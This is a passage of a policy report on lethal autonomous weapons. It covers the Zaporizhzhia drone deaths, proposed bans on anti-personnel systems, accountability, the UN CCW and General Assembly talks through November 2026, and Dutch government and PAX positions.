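Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who supports a ban, doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people had chosen the petrol station and the kind of object to hit, and that older weapons could do what the drone did. PAX's definition is broader, so the treaty would cover the drone if the experts are right that it chose the specific tank and the moment of attack.

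Stop Killer Robots began without victims to point to, and the three civilians since killed by a Russian AI-controlled drone are an awkward example for the campaign. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and blew up before reaching the tanks. The three therefore died because the drone navigated badly, not because its software mistook them for targets, and a badly aimed missile could have killed them in the same way.

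### A ban on anti-personnel weapons

In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states to ensure that any treaty would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called for bans on anti-personnel and unpredictable autonomous weapons. On December 3, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again argued for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

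Supporters of this ban worry about civilians and about soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. *The machines must not choose who dies* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) adds that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it. The ban would also be simpler to apply than a general standard of human control, which requires a judgement about each weapon and each attack.

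The ban would have covered the drones that Kokhanovskyy described, but not the one in Zaporizhzhia, because that drone was searching for propane tanks. The ICRC's restriction on targets would have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, since a petrol station's propane tanks, unlike a missile launcher, are not military by nature. States would need both rules to cover both attacks.

### The accountability gap

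Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, uses the Zaporizhzhia attack to argue that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for such deaths. International criminal law requires intent, and the operators selected a category of target, not a particular victim. When a drone flies without a link to its operator, investigators may be unable to establish afterwards what its sensors detected. The opposing view is that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for taking precautions, whatever it does after launch.

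Other cases would support his argument better than Zaporizhzhia, where investigators could read the drone's code and a court could ask the people who sent explosives to a petrol station in a city what they expected to happen. The gap is wider when a commander takes reasonable care and the weapon then does something nobody could foresee.

PAX's treaty would narrow the accountability gap. It would require users to be able to predict and explain the effects of an attack, so a commander who could not do so would be at fault for launching the weapon. Nobody would have to prove that the commander intended to kill a particular person, although states would still need national laws to punish the offence. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants to make the companies that build these systems liable. That might influence arms makers, but it would be harder to apply to suppliers of ordinary components. The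 Nvidia computer in the Russian drones is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell the computer in Russia and cannot track every resold device.

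## The UN talks and the Dutch government's part in them

Most members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. But the CCW's members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block negotiations, as Russia and the United States did in November 2026. The members agreed instead to spend two more years drafting a document, and left open whether it will be legally binding. They will start from a text that an expert group wrote under a Dutch chair.

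### How the CCW decides

The CCW is a framework to which states add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. It has five protocols, and each binds only the states that join it. The one on blinding lasers had 111 members in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. A government could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and never join it. Governments that block one anyway may fear that it would still bring outside pressure on them, as campaigners are counting on it to do.

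Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 with an informal meeting of experts, and in 2016 the members set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Progress was slow. At one session Russia and the United States objected to listing human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. At their five-yearly Review Conference in 2021, the members agreed only to keep talking, Cyprus Mail (2021) reported.

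In 2023 the members gave the group a more specific task, which was to draft by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). This let governments discuss what a treaty might contain without agreeing that there would be one. The Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch took over as chair in 2024 and wrote a "rolling text", a draft he kept revising as states commented on it.

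Support for turning this draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in favour of moving to negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes the statement as a highlight of that session. A year later, Human Rights Watch put the number of states in favour at 76, 70 of them CCW members.

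Seventy members would be enough to start negotiations on a new protocol. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose one, and if a majority of at least 65 members agrees, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) pointed to this route in case consensus failed. The conference would be open to all states, including those outside the CCW.

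But Article 8 also says that states must adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would use this to claim a veto over the protocol's adoption. A majority could therefore start negotiations under the CCW but might not be able to finish them. Some of the 70 may also hesitate to force a conference on the United States and Russia. Panama was unusual in expressing interest in Article 8 in September.

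### What the experts agreed

The expert group finished its report overnight on September 4, 2026. After more than ten years of talks, it had agreed to describe the weapons under discussion as systems that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by an operator. The description excludes weapons whose users have themselves chosen the specific targets and the time of the attack.

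In den Bosch put his reading of this passage on record before the group adopted it. According to an automatic transcript published by the UN, he said that whether the description applies depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker designed it for. By his reading, it doesn't cover a weapon just because users choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular military formation, but it does if they choose only a category and the weapon picks targets within it.

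On that reading, the UN text would cover a Mini Harpy that dives at any matching radar signal without approval. It might not cover the Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia if the propane tanks at one petrol station count as a specific group that the drone's operators had chosen. PAX's definition would cover that drone.

For weapons that do fit the description, compliance with the law of war requires control and human judgement, according to the report. Armed forces should use them under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of the operation. Where feasible, they should be able to stop or disable the weapon. States should also guard against biased data and against users trusting the machine too readily, and they cannot transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine.

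Much of this matches the conditions PAX wants for weapons that remain legal. But the report is not binding, and Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has. Turkey added that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty.

The text was stronger before the final session. Human Rights Watch reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It refers only to the law of war, while earlier drafts referred to all international law, including human rights law.

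That last cut matters most for PAX, whose test for a legal weapon is whether users can predict, control and explain what it does. In August, ICRC (2026) had specifically supported two passages of the draft. One prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and the other called for predictable and explainable systems. The final text dropped the second, and Brazil complained that it failed to recognise the first as an existing obligation. In den Bosch described the text more favourably, telling CCW members that it still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

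Norway regretted the loss of a rule requiring a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. PAX wants a similar rule. Both PAX and the ICRC seek a ban on weapons that target people, but the text did not include one.

The American delegate was much happier with the result. In the transcript of a September preparatory meeting, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate calls the paragraphs on control and human judgement "critical advances in our collective thinking". This was a real change from the session at which the United States had objected to listing human control at all, although the principle was easier to praise after the rules that would have tested it had been removed.

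### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. On December 2, 2024, it passed another by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia voting against and 15 states abstaining. Klare (2024) reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the 2024 resolution ordered informal talks in New York.

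Officials from 96 countries attended those talks on May 12 and 13, 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). States that have never joined the CCW could take part. The talks covered ethics and security as well as the law of war, but could not produce a treaty text. Article 36, the organisation that had called for a ban in 2012, noted that the resolution fell short of the formal step towards negotiations that some had hoped for. It saw the talks as a chance to work out which rules were needed on issues such as bias and human rights.

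The United States has since joined the opponents. In November 2025 it voted against a further resolution, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved by 156 votes to 5. On October 29, 2026, the committee called on CCW members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

These resolutions show how isolated the opponents are, but they do not bind any state. The Assembly could open its own treaty conference, as it did for nuclear weapons, and a majority there could adopt a text. The October resolution instead sent the question back to the CCW, where Russia and the United States each have a veto.

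A separate conference also might not draw all 163 states. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty, but by September only 76 had backed moving to negotiations. Some governments that want negotiations also want to hold them in the current forum. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned that moving the subject to other forums would deepen divisions.

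### PAX at the talks

PAX works on these talks largely through Stop Killer Robots. Roos Boer made statements in Geneva in September 2025 and March 2026. In its August paper, the coalition asked for negotiations limited to one year and for a ban on anti-personnel systems. It also wrote that the choice of forum for negotiations mattered less than starting them, and that willing states should go ahead without the others if necessary.

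Neither Beenes nor anyone else from PAX appears among the speakers at the September 2026 preparatory session on autonomous weapons. The three civil society speakers came from Maat for Peace, the IHL Youth Initiative and the Institute for Global Negotiations.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The members met in Geneva from November 16 with very different plans for the expert group. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the result:

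| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
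| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report to the members' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about updating is fair, since a treaty negotiated in 2027 could look dated by 2032. But a government could abandon a non-binding document as easily as Google abandoned its pledge on weapons, so rival governments would have little reason to rely on it.

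At the September meeting, Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. India asked for more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. China supported developing rules but wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Singapore, which was open to binding rules in principle, doubted that a treaty would work if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

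The seven states that wanted a protocol within a year replied that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements as they went along. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and a clear majority had backed the plan for a protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that plan failed. Løvold, who favours a treaty, bases part of the account on what delegates said about closed meetings. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding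 elements".

At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the group's task in the text was still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

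Under the mandate the conference adopted, the group will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The instrument will set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. In its 2028 report, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the September text. The group will next meet on March 1, 2027.

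Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots was disappointed and called the result the lowest common denominator. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already deploying the technology. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity but thought the large majority in favour of negotiations sent a strong signal.

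The mandate is slightly better than the one from 2023. The group must now write the instrument, not just a list of elements for one, and it has two years instead of three. Drafting a detailed text line by line is also close to negotiating, whatever term the mandate uses. But the group must adopt its recommendation by consensus, so Russia and the United States can stop a protocol in 2028 as they did in 2026. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to make them elsewhere. That is probably right, unless one of those two governments decides to stop blocking the others.

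### Dutch policy

The Dutch government has moved closer to PAX's position over the past decade, but it has accepted less than PAX asked for. In 2015 two official advisory bodies, one on foreign policy and one on international law, reported that autonomous weapons should remain under meaningful human control, but advised against a ban, which they considered neither practical nor necessary. In their view, a commander could exercise enough control when deciding to launch the weapon, by considering the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. The government adopted this position in 2016.

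The same bodies changed their advice in a December 2021 report. They recommended banning fully autonomous weapons, regulating partially autonomous ones, and having the Dutch armed forces invest in the latter. The cabinet broadly accepted this advice in its June 2022 reply. That year the Netherlands joined Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal but regulated.

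Like the Dutch government, PAX wanted to ban some weapons and regulate others, but they disagreed about what to ban. The Dutch proposal would have banned only weapons that escaped human control altogether, and PAX had already objected that no army would want those. Weapons that seek out and attack people would have stayed legal as long as a commander kept some control over them, so the rules for the remaining weapons mattered much more than the ban. The Dutch government relies on automatic guns such as the Goalkeeper to protect its warships, so it had an obvious interest in keeping the category of regulated weapons wide.

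The Netherlands also worked on military AI outside the CCW, hosting the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with South Korea in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. The call was not binding and banned nothing, so it could not replace the treaty PAX wanted. But it covered military AI in general, including the decision-support systems that the treaty would leave out.

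The Netherlands chaired the expert group from 2024, which gave it influence over the text but limited how far the government could push its own views. As chair, In den Bosch needed agreement from Russia and the United States as much as from Austria. He defended the CCW as a place where states with different security interests and technology could deal with each other directly, and called the September text "a monumental result". The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, described it as an important step that the Netherlands had helped to shape, in a post quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

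Human Rights Watch called the same text "significantly watered down" but still thought it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The chair had no power to outvote any state and could hardly have got more from Russia. The Dutch government had more freedom in November, after the group had finished its work, but it did not join Belgium in putting its name to the proposal for a protocol within a year.
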